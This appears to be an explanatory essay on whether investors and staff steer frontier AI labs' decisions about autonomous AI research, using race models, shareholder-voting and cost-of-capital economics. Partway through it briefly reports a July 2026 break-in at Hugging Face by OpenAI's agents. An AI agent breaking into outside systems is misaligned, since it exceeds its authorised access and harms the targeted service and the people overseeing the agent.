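# Do investors and researchers steer AI labs' decisions about autonomous systems?

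## The decisions, the sources of pressure and what would count as influence

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Building these models takes enormous sums of money and expertise that few people have. Google DeepMind and Meta can draw on advertising profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic have had to raise much of their money from investors. All the labs compete for the same researchers. Investors and researchers both have opinions on how fast the labs should build systems that act, or do AI research, without close human direction. The labs do not necessarily act on those opinions, and a lab may do what its investors or researchers want for reasons that have nothing to do with them.

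### The decisions at issue

The most expensive decision is whether to start a training run, the long computation that produces a model. Pre-training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a body of data, takes the most money and time, as UA.News explains in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A lab can postpone a run or stop it partway. In late 2026 Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model until at least January, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). This is a pause, a temporary halt to some training, testing or deployment. The term means little unless its scope is stated. Anthropic's smaller research projects continued, for instance, and the company says they will make up for part of the delay.

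Once a model exists, the lab must decide whether to sell access to it. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* relays an account by the news site Axios, based on more than two dozen sources, that employees argued over whether future models should stay inside the company and whether training should continue at all.

A lab that keeps a model internal can still use it to help develop the next one, and the model may have more freedom in that work than any customer's copy. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a 2026 paper, points out that customers deal with a model at arm's length, with limited access to sensitive data or infrastructure, whereas a company can give an internal model much more access and have it design experiments, analyse results and write code. In reply to the staff concerns, an Anthropic spokesperson conceded that keeping a model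 internal does not make it safe.

Labs also decide how to divide staff and computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. During its delay, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability work to teams for compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees were to follow, according to UA.News. This kind of decision is the hardest for outsiders to check, because a monitoring engineer may be protecting the public or the company's trade secrets, and quite possibly both.

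Labs have tied some of these choices to published safety frameworks, which set out which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Several frameworks include thresholds for automated AI research. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) quotes one for a model that could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher.

### Autonomous development and recursive self-improvement

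Autonomous development means building AI systems that act for long stretches without human direction, including systems that do AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives an everyday example, in which a routine software upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's model, access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic thinks a person would have needed two or three days.

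Recursive self-improvement occurs when work of that kind goes into building the next model, so that progress speeds up further progress. At the extreme, each version of Claude would build its successor with no human involved, a prospect Axios reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Anthropic reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its successor entirely on its own, and says "we are not there yet". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), uses the term more broadly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for AI's growing role in building AI, and says that this has already started across the industry. The broader sense is more useful for studying decisions, because labs keep deciding how much research to hand over to AI and how closely to watch it. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into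 its codebase.

### Who can press a lab, and with what

Investors can put pressure on a lab through its cost of capital, the return they require before they will fund it. If they come to think the lab is reckless, or too timid to earn back what it spends, they can demand a larger stake for the same cash or decline to invest. A refusal would hurt because labs sign compute commitments, long-term contracts for computing capacity that they often have to pay for whether or not they use it. The legal form of a company matters too. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. That gives its leaders some room to disappoint shareholders, but the company still has to fund its operations.

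CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from a Washington think tank, predicts that commercial incentives will significantly affect how AI capabilities develop. Investors do not always push for speed, and may favor caution because a lab's researchers do. One OpenAI investor told Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, that chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

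Researchers can put pressure on a lab by withholding their work. Their leverage is the amount the lab would lose if particular employees left or refused a task. It is very large for a few people, and Curi reports pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after. Most employees have far less leverage, and automation may erode it. Anthropic reports an experiment on one open research problem, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of a measured performance gap in about a week, while Claude-powered agents closed 97 per cent over 800 cumulative hours. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. But if labs can use compute to do more of their research, leverage would probably concentrate in the people who decide what is worth studying.

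Governments can forbid a release or shut a company out of part of its market. In mid-2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Governments can also offer contracts, or one national rule in place of many state ones. Even before a law is passed, a company that expects it has reason to prepare for it and try to shape it. People close to the labs told Curi that companies now see some regulation as inevitable and concentrate on getting favourable terms.

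Rival labs put pressure on a lab by continuing their own work. If one lab stops, another can take its customers and its lead, and hire its disappointed staff. Anthropic argues that a pause by a single lab would mostly change who the front-runner is, and says it would expect to slow or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Rivals can therefore also influence a lab by slowing down themselves. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) that OpenAI said pausing work on its strongest models in September 2026 did real harm to its competitive position.

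### Exit and voice

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people can press a declining organisation by leaving it, which he called exit, or from inside by voting, bargaining, petitioning or objecting, which he called voice. IRPP, a Canadian policy institute, gives the example of an unhappy shareholder, who can sell, or keep the shares and agitate for better management. An unhappy employee can quit or complain to the boss, as Lowenstein (2025) puts it, and may choose to complain out of loyalty, Hirschman's third factor.

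Staff at AI labs used both voice and exit in the summer of 2026. More than 1,000 signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, an example of voice, and the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning, an example of exit. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* describes both events.

Exit and voice can work against each other. Hirschman observed that when richer families leave a failing public school, the school loses the parents whose complaints carried most weight. A lab whose most worried researchers resign may likewise have fewer people left to object to its next decision. For investors, selling shares to another shareholder takes no cash out of the company. The sale hurts the company only if enough people sell to lower the share price, which makes the next round of fundraising more expensive, whereas refusing to buy newly issued shares deprives the company of money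 directly. Employees also differ from customers in that an employer can dismiss a person who objects. *Hirschman and Voice*, a chapter on applying these ideas to the workplace, stresses that power needs closer scrutiny there.

### A test for influence

Pressure steers a lab if it leads the lab to make a costly decision that it would not otherwise have made. This idea comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who argued in *The Concept of Power* that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something "that B would not otherwise do". Nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what the lab would have done without the pressure.

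Dahl turned the definition into a subtraction. Let p₁ be the probability that B acts when A applies pressure, and p₂ the probability that B acts when A does not. The amount of A's power is then

M = p₁ − p₂

He imagines a student who has a 1 per cent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 99 per cent chance if his professor threatens to fail him. The power of the threat, M, is the difference between the two, 0.98. If the professor only mentioned the book and the chance stayed at 1 per cent, M would be zero, even if the student happened to read it.

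As an invented example, suppose a lab would delay a risky training run with probability 0.6 if its staff petitioned for a delay, and 0.5 if they did not. M is the difference, 0.1. Suppose also that a petition never stops a delay that would otherwise have happened. Then in five out of six cases where a delay followed a petition, the lab would have delayed anyway. The second assumption could be false, because requests can have the opposite effect, which can make M negative. Dahl mentions a son who goes swimming precisely when asked to stay and mow the lawn.

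Dahl adds two conditions that an investigator can check. The pressure must come before the response, and the parties must be connected in some way. The public record alone can mislead about timing. In one of his examples, a company president announces policies and everyone complies, but the head of sales had proposed each policy to him beforehand. Coincidence can also mislead. Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price in premarket trading on the day the staff fears about unreleased models became public, as IBTimes UK noted in *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. That alone does not show that the fears caused the fall, let alone that the fall influenced management.

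To count as influence, a change must expose the lab to some loss, because statements alone are easy to make. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a credible signal as a pledge whose maker will suffer political, reputational or financial harm for backing down. A decision can also bring an immediate loss, such as lost sales or idle computers. Changes of wording often involve neither kind of loss. Employees told Curi that they had helped to move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers, and the company did come to support a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. The employees may well be right, but a new position on a bill is not a decision about training or release, and until such a law binds OpenAI, the company has given up little that an outsider could measure.

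A costly decision may still be one that the leaders wanted all along. Dahl illustrates this with a man on a street corner who commands every driver to keep to the right, which they would have done anyway. Amodei dates his work on AI risk to 2016, so employees who ask him for caution could be like that man. Yet he also says in his September essay that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, so something has since changed his mind. He attributes the change to the speed-up from AI building AI and to the July 2026 break-in at the model-hosting site Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, not to his staff or investors. His account is some evidence that they didn't sway him, but it doesn't settle the question, because a chief executive has reasons to present a concession as a conviction.

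The break-in raises a further problem, because an accident can alarm staff, investors and leaders at once and lead them to act alike even if none of them influenced the others. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* attributes the agreement among rival chief executives partly to a change in the evidence. Similarly, an OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that what the company sees in its own technology ultimately drives its policy positions.

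This explanation is plausible, but it does not rule out staff influence. The accident may have alarmed the staff, who then persuaded the leaders. In that case, the lab would have acted differently if the staff had stayed silent. The sequence of events would look the same either way. A comparison with a lab that had the same information but a quieter staff could help distinguish the two explanations. So could a decision whose details matched the staff's requests and went beyond what the accident warranted.

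### Selection

Researchers and investors choose which labs to join or fund, so a cautious lab will tend to attract cautious researchers and patient funders, and a lab that promises speed will attract people who want speed. A lab and its staff may therefore agree only because like-minded people applied. Selection can also hide influence. If a lab softens a plan because it expects certain candidates to reject its offers or certain funds not to invest, there will be no protest or refusal to record.

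In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims to have used selection to influence other companies. He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, "almost without fail" then take more interest in the practice. If so, a researcher's choice of employer puts pressure on the labs that lost the recruit as well as rewarding the one that won. But Amodei has an interest in the claim being believed, he names no practice or company, and taking an interest in a practice is far from committing resources to it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may cite the practice to seem a good cultural fit, and that rivals will then overestimate how much it matters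 to recruitment.

### Kinds of evidence

Economic models can show which way money or scarce staff should push a lab, given certain assumptions. Studies of other industries can sometimes compare firms that came under pressure with similar firms that did not, which is the closest available evidence of what would have happened without the pressure. Contracts and filings show who has the right to demand what, and the record of pauses and releases shows what a lab gave up and when. Protests and resignations help show when pressure occurred and whether it was connected to a decision. Surveys and job moves help show who chooses to work at which lab. Comparing promises with later conduct distinguishes statements from decisions that required a lab to give something up.

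## What economic models predict about money, staff and racing

Researchers have modelled shareholders who vote or sell, investors who avoid certain stocks, and races between AI developers. No single model seems to cover all three, so readers have to combine the findings themselves.

### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level, and otherwise works safely.

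A team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe AI at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The teams' abilities vary over a range μ. When μ is large, skimping on precautions gains a team little because abilities differ so much, but when μ is small, a team that skimps can easily beat a more able one.

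In the simplest case no team knows any team's capability, including its own. To find the equilibrium, the point at which no team gains by changing its choice alone, suppose that every team has chosen s and one of them considers cutting its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, because the AI works with probability s either way and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. So the benefit of the cut is εse/μ. The cost arises only if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. In that event it has added ε to the risk of disaster, so the cost is ε/n. Benefit and cost balance when

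s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least as large as en, the teams choose full safety, s = 1.

When μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 if there are two teams and 0.2 if there are five, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. A team's carelessness does harm only if that team wins. With five teams, each wins one race in five instead of one in two, so it has less to lose from being careless, although the temptation to cut corners is no greater. If two teams both took full precautions, each would have an even chance of building a safe AI, which is worth 0.5 to it. In equilibrium each gets 0.25, so both would prefer the careful outcome, but neither can reach it alone.

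Armstrong and colleagues thought this kind of ignorance described AI research fairly well in 2013, when organisations knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. Labs now compare their models on public benchmarks, so the paper's other two cases probably fit better. If each team knows only its own capability x, weaker teams take more risks than strong ones, and the equilibrium safety level is s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. If every capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but its safety level is only Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. If it took any more care, the runner-up would gain by dropping its own precautions and overtaking it.

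With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity and number of teams | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, two teams | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| e = 0.5, two teams | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, five teams | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, and in every column it rises with the number of teams. Outside the table, more teams can reduce the risk when μ is large and teams know only their own capability, because only weak teams gamble and they seldom win against several rivals. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. None of these percentages is a forecast, since nobody knows how to measure e or μ for real labs. The direction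 of each effect is more useful, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers and trust-building on that basis.

Secrecy between rivals is a less attractive remedy than it appears in the table. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can undermine trust. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing tends to produce secrecy anyway, which hinders public debate about the risks, and that racing diverts time and resources from safety research. The race model leaves out both effects.

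Investors' incentives also depend on who is harmed when things go wrong. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a disaster ruins everybody. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds in which safe developers spend more and move more slowly, while a developer that cuts corners bears the risk itself. The second model fits a botched release that drives away a lab's customers. An investor in such a lab has a financial reason to ask for care, even if she cares about nobody else, but she has much less reason if the harm falls mostly on outsiders.

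*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence on how people behave in such games. Participants raced an opponent and could choose unsafe development to go faster. They responded to the opponent's previous choice and to their own position, and those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often. This fits the public-information case reasonably well, since the danger to the leader in that case comes from a runner-up willing to drop its precautions. It also suggests that underestimating the risk is not the only cause of recklessness. But unlike a lab's executives, the participants did not have to persuade a funder or keep a research team.

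### How money could enter the race

Armstrong and colleagues' model contains no investors. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model but interprets capability as how quickly a firm can develop transformative AI given its talent, money and other resources. Any further connection to investors is interpretation, though the algebra it requires is short.

Investors could reduce safety by funding more teams. If two labs are racing with μ = 1 and e = 1, and investors fund three more of equal promise, safety falls from 0.5 to 0.2. This could happen even if each investor backed its lab because the founders seemed careful.

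Investors could also raise the prize. Suppose that whoever wins safely collects a private fortune worth v on top of the original 1. The equation stays the same, except that (e + v)/(1 + v) replaces e. Five teams with e = 0.5 choose a safety level of 0.4 without the fortune, 0.27 with v = 1, and 0.21 with v = 9. A large private reward therefore has the same effect as more enmity, because teams that would have been fairly content to see a rival succeed now have something to lose if it does. Where enmity is already at its maximum, the fortune changes nothing, because it increases a team's loss from its own disaster in the same proportion as its loss from a rival's win.

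The effect of investment on safety also depends on which lab receives it. When capabilities are public and e = 1, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses safety of 0.4. If investors finance the runner-up until the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety drops to 0.1. Funding the leader has the opposite effect, so in this case a more even contest is less safe. An investor with stakes in several labs cares less about which of them wins, so its own e is low, but it is doubtful that the labs' managers share its indifference.

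The model does not include time or labs' cash reserves, so it cannot represent a lab that must release a product before its cash runs out. It therefore probably understates the pressure from compute commitments.

### When rivals hold back

The race equilibrium assumes that teams cannot make an agreement and keep it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list five conditions that make cooperation easier: high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside. A two-lab game shows what each one means. Let p be the probability that the other lab will be careful. Let A be a lab's payoff if both are careful, B if it alone is careful, C if it alone is careless, and D if both are careless. Being careful is then the better choice if

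pA + (1 − p)B > pC + (1 − p)D

High trust means a high p, the probability a lab assigns to its rival being careful. Shared upside means a high A, the payoff to each lab when both are careful. Low exposure means that B, the payoff to a lab that is careful alone, is not too low. Low advantage means a low C, so a lab gains little by exploiting a careful rival. Shared downside means a low D, so both labs do badly if both are careless.

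Suppose a lab's payoff is 8 if both it and its rival are careful (A), 0 if only the lab is careful (B), 7 if only the rival is careful (C) and 2 if neither is (D). Being careful is then the lab's better choice only if it thinks the probability that its rival will be careful is more than two-thirds. If something raises B from 0 to 1, that probability only has to be more than one-half. If C is 10, being careful is never the better choice, because even a lab that is certain its rival will be careful gains more by not being careful itself.

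Investors and staff could change these numbers. A compute bill that falls due during a pause lowers B, and a funder willing to cover it raises B again. OpenAI's complaint that pausing in September 2026 damaged its competitive position concerns B. Investors who pay a premium for the front-runner raise C, while researchers who would refuse to work for a lab that broke a joint pause lower it. Askell and colleagues also want to correct mistaken beliefs, such as an excessive focus on relative gains and the idea that developers' interests conflict more than they do. That should help where the numbers are already favourable and people have misread them, but it will not help a lab that has correctly concluded that C is 10.

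### Selling shares and voting them

Unlike the investors discussed so far, some investors in *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) care about other people. Each firm in the model is dirty or clean. A dirty firm does harm h to society, and becoming clean costs it d, so the change is worthwhile for society when h is greater than d. An investor gives other people's welfare a weight λ, from 0 for someone wholly selfish to 1 for someone who counts others as much as herself. For a frontier lab, "dirty" could mean starting a risky training run now, and "clean" could mean waiting until the safeguards are ready. The paper is about pollution and doesn't make this comparison.

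Suppose that r investors each own an equal share of a firm and hold a binding vote on whether it should become clean. Each votes as though her vote will decide the matter. Becoming clean costs her d/r. Everyone else gains h from the cleaner environment and loses the rest of the cost, (1 − 1/r)d. She therefore votes for clean if

λ[h − (1 − 1/r)d] > d/r

As r grows, her personal loss approaches zero, and the condition becomes h > d for any λ above zero. A benevolent planner would use the same rule, so voting produces the best result for society if most investors care even slightly about other people. If most care about nobody else, voting does not reduce the harm.

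Broccardo and colleagues apply this to the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could have incinerated a toxic substance but released it into the Ohio River. Incineration would have cost $19 million, while the pollution cost society an estimated $350 million. The Bronfman family owned about a fifth of DuPont, so its share of the incineration cost would have been $3.8 million. The family would have favoured incineration only if its λ was above roughly 0.01, though Broccardo and colleagues have no evidence that it took part in the decision. Incineration would have cost someone with a diversified portfolio worth $500,000 today 19 cents.

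Selling works much less well. When concerned investors sell, the price falls and other investors buy the cheaper shares. If a tenth of investors refuse to hold dirty firms, the value of those firms falls by only a tenth of the cost of becoming clean. Some firms do switch, but fewer than one would expect from the number of sellers. Each seller also gives up part of her own return for a benefit that goes mostly to others, so only people with a high λ will do it. If even the most public-spirited investor has λh below three-quarters of d, the only equilibrium is one in which nobody sells. With DuPont's figures, that means a λ below 0.04. Voting avoids this problem, as taxation does, because once a majority has chosen, the shareholders who voted against also pay their share.

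When most investors are selfish, exit can still achieve a little, while a shareholder vote achieves nothing. Exit also attracts more attention, because a boycott makes news each time a well-known person joins, whereas a vote makes news twice at most. Broccardo and colleagues think exit is the better way to change people's minds. They add that a determined minority may use it to force firms to make changes that cost more than the harm they prevent.

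To apply the voting theorem to a lab, suppose a delay would cost the lab $5 billion and spare outsiders $50 billion in expected harm. A small, diversified shareholder with a hundred-millionth of the company would lose $50 and should vote for the delay. A funder with 20 per cent would lose $1 billion, and would need a λ above about 0.02 to vote for it. Chief executives listen to large owners, who are the most likely to put profit first, according to the theorem.

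Investors may also be unable to win a vote. Broccardo and colleagues note that Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Facebook, now Meta, and that founders who expect trouble can write supermajority rules or extra-vote shares into a company's charter. The theorem also assumes that everybody knows h. In AI, people disagree about the size of h, and managers know more about their models than shareholders do.

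A bigger difficulty is that when a lab delays a training run, a rival may carry out a similar one. The pollution model doesn't have this problem, because a firm that becomes clean makes as much as before and leaves its competitors no opening. If nine-tenths of the harm from a training run would happen anyway, the delay prevents only $5 billion of harm and costs $5 billion, so even a perfectly conscientious shareholder has no reason to support it. She might support a delay that several labs undertook together. The theorem therefore supports votes on joint restraint more strongly than votes on a lone pause, but shareholders of one company cannot order its competitors to stop.

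### What refusal does to the cost of capital

Voting costs an investor little if somebody lets her vote. Where nobody does, she can still hope that selling will make the company's money dearer. Berk and van Binsbergen (2021), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, work out by how much. Their approximation is

change in cost of capital ≈ MRP × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

MRP is the market risk premium, the extra return investors expect for holding shares instead of a safe asset. V is the fraction of the stock market that the shunned companies make up, γ is the fraction of investors' wealth that belongs to those who refuse to hold them, and ρ is the correlation between the shunned companies' returns and those of the rest.

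Other investors must hold the shares that objectors sell. The term γ/(1 − γ) is the ratio of the objectors' wealth to the remaining investors' wealth, so it measures how much extra the remaining investors must absorb. The term 1 − ρ² measures how different the shunned shares are from the others. If the two groups of shares rise and fall together, an investor can swap one for the other with little effect on her portfolio, so a tiny discount will persuade her to buy the shunned shares.

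For the American stock market, Berk and van Binsbergen use an MRP of 6 per cent, a V of 27 per cent, a γ of 2 per cent and a ρ of 0.93, which gives 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 of a percentage point. Sorting the stocks differently gives 0.79 basis points. If a third of all wealth took part, which is the industry's own highest estimate, the figure would be 10.6 basis points. Berk and van Binsbergen calculate that objectors would need to make up more than 80 per cent of the market to have a significant effect. They also found hardly any change in price when companies joined or left a social index.

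The calculation changes for a lab that needs tens of billions of dollars from a few funders. Suppose, with invented figures, that the funders able to invest that much keep 20 per cent of their wealth in frontier labs, that funders with 30 per cent of the group's wealth refuse to invest, and that lab shares have a correlation of 0.6 with the funders' other holdings. With the same risk premium, the formula gives about 33 basis points. The full version also multiplies by the variance of the shunned shares relative to the market's. Berk and van Binsbergen can drop this term because their two groups of stocks are about equally volatile. If lab shares are twice as volatile as the market, the term equals 4, and the result rises to about 1.3 percentage points.

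That is about 300 times the published estimate, but it might still change very little. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and returns $20 billion after three years. If investors require 15 per cent a year, the return is worth $13.2 billion today. If they require 16.3 per cent, it is worth $12.7 billion, and the lab would still build the data centre. The higher rate would rule out only projects that were barely worth doing.

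Yet the formula assumes that somebody always buys if the price is low enough, whereas a funding round can fail. Suppose that a lab needs $30 billion and that each of five funders can supply at most $8 billion. If one refuses on grounds of conscience, the lab can still raise $32 billion. If two refuse, it is $6 billion short and the project stops, because the others have no more to give even if the lab offers them better terms. The effect of a refusal therefore depends on how much more money funders can supply than the lab needs, which the cost of capital does not measure.

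Berk and van Binsbergen argue, by contrast, that refusing to finance a profitable project rarely matters, because plenty of other investors will step in. For an AI lab, that is probably true only if the lab still has other willing investors. They would prefer socially minded investors to fund worthwhile projects that lose money, or to acquire votes and use them. At a lab, such a project could be safety research that managers would not otherwise fund.

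Managers may also respond to a cost of capital that differs from the one in market data. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Climate Capitalists* describes research that uses companies' conference calls to measure what they believe they pay for capital. It also describes how cheaper financing for green projects can shift a firm towards them. If lab executives believe that a reputation for recklessness raises their cost of capital, they may act on that belief even where the formula gives them no reason to.

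### What a researcher's departure costs

A lab can pay one investor's bill with another investor's money. It cannot always do one researcher's work with another researcher. The loss depends on how good the replacement is, and ordinary bargaining arithmetic gives

L = V − max(0, W − R)

Here L is the researcher's leverage and V is what the lab would lose if she left and nobody took over her work (this V is different from the one in the cost-of-capital formula). W is the part of V that a replacement would supply, and R is the cost of finding, hiring and training the replacement. L equals V if no replacement is worth hiring, and falls to R if an equally good one is available.

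Suppose V is $100 million, W is $60 million and R is $20 million. Replacing the researcher recovers $40 million, which leaves her with leverage of $60 million. If she wants the lab to delay a model at a cost of $500 million, the lab will refuse. If ten such researchers are certain to leave together, the lab stands to lose $600 million and should agree to the delay. It may lose even more, because none of them would be there to train their replacements. But if the lab thinks there is only a 50% chance that they will leave, the expected loss is $300 million, and it will risk losing them.

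A threat to leave therefore has to be believable as well as damaging to the lab. An offer of hundreds of millions of dollars suggests that the lab would lose a great deal without the person. But it also gives her a great deal to lose by leaving, particularly if much of the pay is stock she would forfeit, so her employer may reasonably doubt that she will go.

AI that can do research could reduce researchers' leverage. If AI agents could replace $90 million of the researcher's $100 million contribution, at a switching cost of $5 million, her leverage would fall from $60 million to $15 million. All ten researchers together could then threaten a loss of only $150 million, so the lab would go ahead with its $500 million plan even though their opinions hadn't changed.

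A researcher who directs many agents may instead become more valuable, because her judgement now shapes much more work. If V rises to $400 million and the best available replacement would supply $200 million at a switching cost of $20 million, her leverage is $220 million. Labs' own measurements of how much research they have automated are therefore not enough to determine who is losing power, which also depends on whether the agents replace a person's work or multiply it.

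Broccardo and colleagues treat staff who refuse to work for a dirty firm much like customers who boycott its products. In a competitive labour market, the dirty firm pays a higher wage to attract selfish workers, who take the jobs that the others turn down. The boycott works better when higher pay attracts fewer extra workers, so highly qualified people are a promising group for it. If a single employer dominates the market, a large enough group of objectors can make it clean up without losing anything, because the employer would rather do that than recruit only from the remaining workers. Frontier labs fit neither case, because they are few but compete fiercely for the same people.

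Resignations in protest can help a risky project go ahead, an effect that a bargaining calculation for one person misses. Suppose that a lab employs 100 researchers and needs 70 for the project, but 40 are cautious and refuse to work on it. With only 60 left, the project cannot start. Then 20 of the cautious researchers resign in protest, and the lab spends some money and a few months replacing them with people who have no objection. It now has 80 willing researchers, and the project goes ahead. If the 20 had stayed and kept refusing, the lab would have had to persuade them, dismiss them or give up. Shareholders face the same difficulty. Berk and van Binsbergen point out that people who sell for reasons of conscience probably care more about the company's conduct than the people who buy from them.

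The effect of a walkout also depends on where the departing researchers go. In the public-information race with e = 1, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses safety of 0.4. If the researchers take 0.1 of capability out of the field, the lead and the leader's safety both fall to 0.3. If they take that 0.1 to the runner-up, both fall to 0.2. A walkout from the strongest lab can thus make the race more dangerous, even when everyone who left wanted it to be safer. The calculation leaves out what the leader learns about its staff from the walkout, and the possibility that people who have worked at both labs may lower the enmity between them. Those effects could be larger, but nobody has measured them.

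### Whether safety sells

All the race results assume that precautions slow a team down. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the model on the forum LessWrong, suggested that teams may need some safety for their systems to work in the real world at all. If customers prefer careful labs, then caution also helps a lab compete, at least up to a point.

It is easy to put this into the model. Let the score be c − κs, where κ is what a unit of safety costs a team in the race once it has counted any benefit from customers and recruits. In the original model κ = 1. The no-information equilibrium becomes

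s = μ/(κen)

again with a ceiling of 1. Suppose that precautions earn back half of what they cost, so κ = 0.5. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams now choose full safety, but five teams choose only 0.4. For five teams to choose full safety, precautions would have to earn back four-fifths of their cost. So the objection is right that safety which sells reduces the conflict. Whether it removes the conflict depends on how many labs are racing and how much they mind losing. If careful labs attract better researchers, as Amodei believes, then κ is lower still.

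Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion with an argument that does not involve customers. People who favour racing to artificial general intelligence see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing is not in a racer's own interest, because it increases the danger to everyone, including the racer, makes opponents more likely to race too, and may bring smaller rewards than it seems to offer. This is persuasive for a developer that ranks a rival's safe success well above a catastrophe, but a developer with e close to 1 does not rank them that way. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* know exactly how much risk they are taking and still take it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit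 risk of losing control if the alternative is falling behind a rival.

The commercial argument also covers some kinds of safety better than others. Customers can tell when an assistant leaks their files or deletes their work, and can switch to another lab, but they can't tell how closely a lab watches a model that only its own researchers use. For a lab that sells safety, κ will therefore be low for the precautions customers see and close to 1 for those they don't, which include almost all precautions on autonomous research inside the lab. The lab's own researchers do see these, so if κ falls there, it will probably be because some of them would leave over weak precautions and the lab could not easily replace them.

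## Evidence from other industries

Nobody has measured how a frontier lab's precautions change when it has to pay more for capital, or how much pay its researchers would give up to work for a lab whose conduct they approve of. Economists have measured similar things in older industries, where they can compare hundreds or thousands of firms. Their results could replace some of the invented numbers in the models if there is good reason to think AI labs would respond as cement makers or drug companies do.

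### Selling shares in companies that operated in South Africa

During the campaign against apartheid, many universities, churches and pension funds sold their shares in companies that did business in South Africa. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) studied how those companies' share prices moved around particular announcements, such as a fund's decision to sell or a company's decision to leave the country, and found almost no effect. The cost-of-capital formula also implies little effect when the sellers own a small part of the market.

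This method can miss small losses. If South Africa supplied 1 per cent of a company's profits, losing all of that profit should lower its share price by about 1 per cent, which is an ordinary day's movement. Many companies still left the country. If the campaign influenced them, it was probably through bad publicity or the threat of losing customers rather than the share price.

The result should apply to a publicly traded lab, but it is a poor guide to a private funding round with few possible funders.

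### What polluters do when capital becomes dearer

Campaigners who try to raise a polluter's cost of capital usually assume that it will then pollute less. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, found that heavy polluters do the opposite. They define a firm's impact elasticity as

impact elasticity = ∂(environmental impact)/∂(cost of capital)

They measure impact by greenhouse gas emissions per unit of output, and higher emissions count as a more negative impact. A negative elasticity therefore means that the firm emits more per unit of output when its cost of capital rises.

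Hartzmark and Shue sorted firms into five groups by the previous year's emissions. The average firm in the dirtiest group emitted 261 times as much as the average firm in the cleanest. Travelers, an insurer, emits about 1 ton of carbon per million dollars of revenue, while Martin Marietta, a supplier of heavy building materials, emits about 1,000. For the same revenue, a 0.1 per cent cut by Martin Marietta would save as much carbon as Travelers would save by eliminating its emissions entirely.

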